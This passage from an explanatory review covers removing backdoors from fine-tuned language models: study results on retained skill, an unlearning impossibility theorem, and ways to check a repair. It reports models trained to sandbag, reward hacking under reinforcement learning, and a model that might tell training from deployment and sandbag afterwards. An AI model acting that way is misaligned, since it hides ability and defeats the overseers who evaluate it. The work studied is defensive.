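None of the three studies reports retained gain. Bouger and colleagues checked three general benchmarks and found that removing a backdoor changed scores about as little as training on the same text without triggers. Planting the backdoors, which took about 200 million tokens of mostly ordinary web text, did more harm. It lowered the smaller Qwen model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 60.3 to 54.0. A defender who followed the same procedure could damage the clinic's medical French before she began the removal.

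In tests by Huang and colleagues, the original model completed 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, depending on the type of task, and the repaired agents stayed in about the same range. The poisoned fine-tuning had not made the agents noticeably better, so there was no gain for the repair to remove. In one test, two of the seven backdoors cut task success to 4% or less at the team's usual learning rate, but they did much less damage at a lower one.

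Iwahana and colleagues came closest to testing a co-learned skill in a smaller experiment on school mathematics. They fine-tuned models on 2,989 problems with correct answers and 748 problems with a trigger and wrong answers. They included the dummy backdoor in the same training, then removed it.

| Model | Accuracy without a trigger, before and after removal | Accuracy with the unknown trigger, before and after removal |
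|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 69.5%, 72.0% | 2.0%, 70.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 76.0%, 72.0% | 1.0%, 77.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 53.5%, 45.5% | 0.5%, 46.0% |

The repaired models solved about as many problems with the unknown trigger as without it, so they used their mathematical ability in both cases. This is better evidence of repair than a low ASR alone, because a model could also have a low ASR if it gave a different wrong answer.

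This still doesn't measure how much of the gain was retained, because the paper gives no scores from before the fine-tune. If Mistral started at 40%, for instance, the drop of 8 points would be more than half of its gain. The removal stage also trained the models on 747 more problems with correct answers, which could have hidden some damage to the skill.

### What a forget set leaves out

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that finding the poisoned examples is not always enough to match a clean retrain. They study forget-only unlearning, in which the defender has the trained model and the examples to forget but none of the other training data.

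Their simplest example is a learner that sets a cut-off at the smallest number labelled "positive". Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 10 and 40, and another has them at 10 and 90. Both produce the same model, with a cut-off of 10. If the defender has to make the model forget the example at 10, the correct result is the cut-off that retraining without it would give, which is 40 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. But she has the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so no method can give her the right answer for both unless she can also see the remaining examples.

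The general theorem covers N datasets that produce identical models but need very different ones after the same deletion. Let ε be the largest permitted difference between the unlearned model's distribution and that of the retrained one, with zero meaning that they match exactly. Then

ε ≥ log N + (1/γ) log(1 − u)

Here γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how one measures the difference. The term u is the chance that a retrained model ends up too far from its target after the method adds any random noise it uses. When u is close to zero, ε must be at least about 0.7 for two such datasets and 6.9 for a thousand.

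Forget-only unlearning can still succeed if the trained model has memorised enough about its data. Let M be the model, S the dataset, and W_i the model that retraining would give after deleting the set U_i. The amount of information M must hold about S is at least

I(M; S) ≥ Σ_i H(W_i | W_1, …, W_{i−1}, U_1, …, U_i) − an allowance for error

Each term measures the information that one retrained model would add to the deletion requests and the earlier retrained models. Suppose the cut-off learner has 10,000 examples, each with 1,024 possible positions, and must handle requests to delete up to 100 of them. In the dataset that the proof constructs, the ordinary model contains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information about its data. To support exact unlearning, it would need at least 100 × 10 = 1,000 bits, which is more than a single cut-off can hold.

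The gap can be even wider. In an example with ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a line, the positive and negative labels cancel out, so every fitted coefficient is zero. The model then contains no information about which dataset it was trained on. Exact unlearning would still require about 0.2 bits of information per training example, even if the defender only deletes one example at a time.

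These bounds give the clinic a reason to keep its 9,900 honest examples after training. A defender who has only θ and the 100 poisoned examples may be unable to tell what the model would have learned from the honest data alone. Some existing methods try to replace the missing honest examples with synthetic ones or with statistics saved during training.

The theorem is less informative about large language models than about cut-offs. It covers the worst case over all datasets and deletion requests, and Radić and colleagues have not worked out the bounds for modern architectures. Large models also memorise a great deal, but it is not known whether defenders can use that information for unlearning. The leaks that the trigger scanner relies on are not entirely encouraging, since the models reproduced the poison better than the clean examples a defender would want to keep.

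Nor does the bound apply to a defender who only wants to neutralise a known trigger, because she can do that with new prompts.

### Restoring an ability that a model withholds

After a repair, a low score on the skill may mean that the model has lost the ability or has only stopped using it. Experiments with the password-locked models showed that good demonstrations can bring back a hidden ability. For very capable models, though, people may be unable to write good demonstrations or judge the answers reliably.

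In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) trained a capable model to sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then tried to recover its full performance using only weaker models as supervisors.

When the supervisor was only moderately weaker than the model, fine-tuning on its demonstrations restored nearly all the hidden performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning stopped the sandbagging but did not bring the model up to its full ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the supervisor rates highly, then restored the remaining performance.

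Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model earns high ratings without doing better work. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model already gives. If a sandbagging model never makes a serious attempt, its best-rated answers will be those that fool the supervisor. Training the model first on mediocre demonstrations gets it to make real attempts, and reinforcement learning can then reinforce the best of them.

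The method works only if the model can't distinguish training from deployment (real use). If it can, it may perform well throughout training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. In effect, it then has a backdoor whose trigger is any sign of deployment, such as a different prompt format or a later date. To remove every such sign, the defender would have to know what the model might detect, which is much like having to know the trigger.

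The model had these abilities before the researchers taught it to hide them, so the experiments don't show whether a new, more fragile skill would also come back. The experiments still give the clinic a reason to try a little retraining on sound answers before concluding that a repair has destroyed the skill.

### Checking the result

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR). Testing the model on additional ordinary questions doesn't help, because even a million of them would probably not include the clinic's odd token.

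She can get indirect evidence by planting practice backdoors in copies of the model, applying her repair and measuring how many survive. But this only tests the repair on backdoors like her own, and the attacker's may be different. In Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, the dummy method left an ASR of at most 7% on jailbreak backdoors when the goals matched and at least 48% when they didn't, so a defender who had practised only on matching goals would have been far too confident in her repair.

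A recovered trigger gives more direct evidence, but it can mislead in a similar way. A repair that uses an approximate trigger may stop the model from responding to the approximation while the real trigger still works. Testing many variations of the recovered string would reduce this risk, as would keeping some of them out of the repair and using them only for the final test.

Looking inside the model doesn't conclusively show whether a working backdoor remains either. Huang and colleagues examined one agent after a successful repair and found that it answered normally when the original trigger was present, although traces of the trigger remained in its middle layers. Their agents could also learn to announce a trigger every time without ever acting on it. Signs that a model recognises a trigger therefore don't prove that it has a working backdoor. If the defender finds no such signs, she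 may have looked in the wrong place. If she is still unsure, she can add a monitor that watches for triggered behaviour at run time.

A defender can measure retained gain without knowing the trigger, but needs a large enough test of the skill. Suppose the clinic's fine-tune raised accuracy from 60% to 75% and the repaired model scores 70%. With 200 questions, the standard error of the repaired model's score is about 3 points, a fifth of the whole gain. With 5,000 questions, it is about 0.6 points. Even a large test can miss damage to something the model learned from only a few examples, such as the treatment of a rare disease, if it has no questions on that topic.

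The clinic can measure retained gain but not ASR. The hospital that read the security bulletin can measure ASR, but it can't measure retained gain unless it has an exam score for θ₀. If the hospital tells the clinic what the odd token is, the clinic can measure both.
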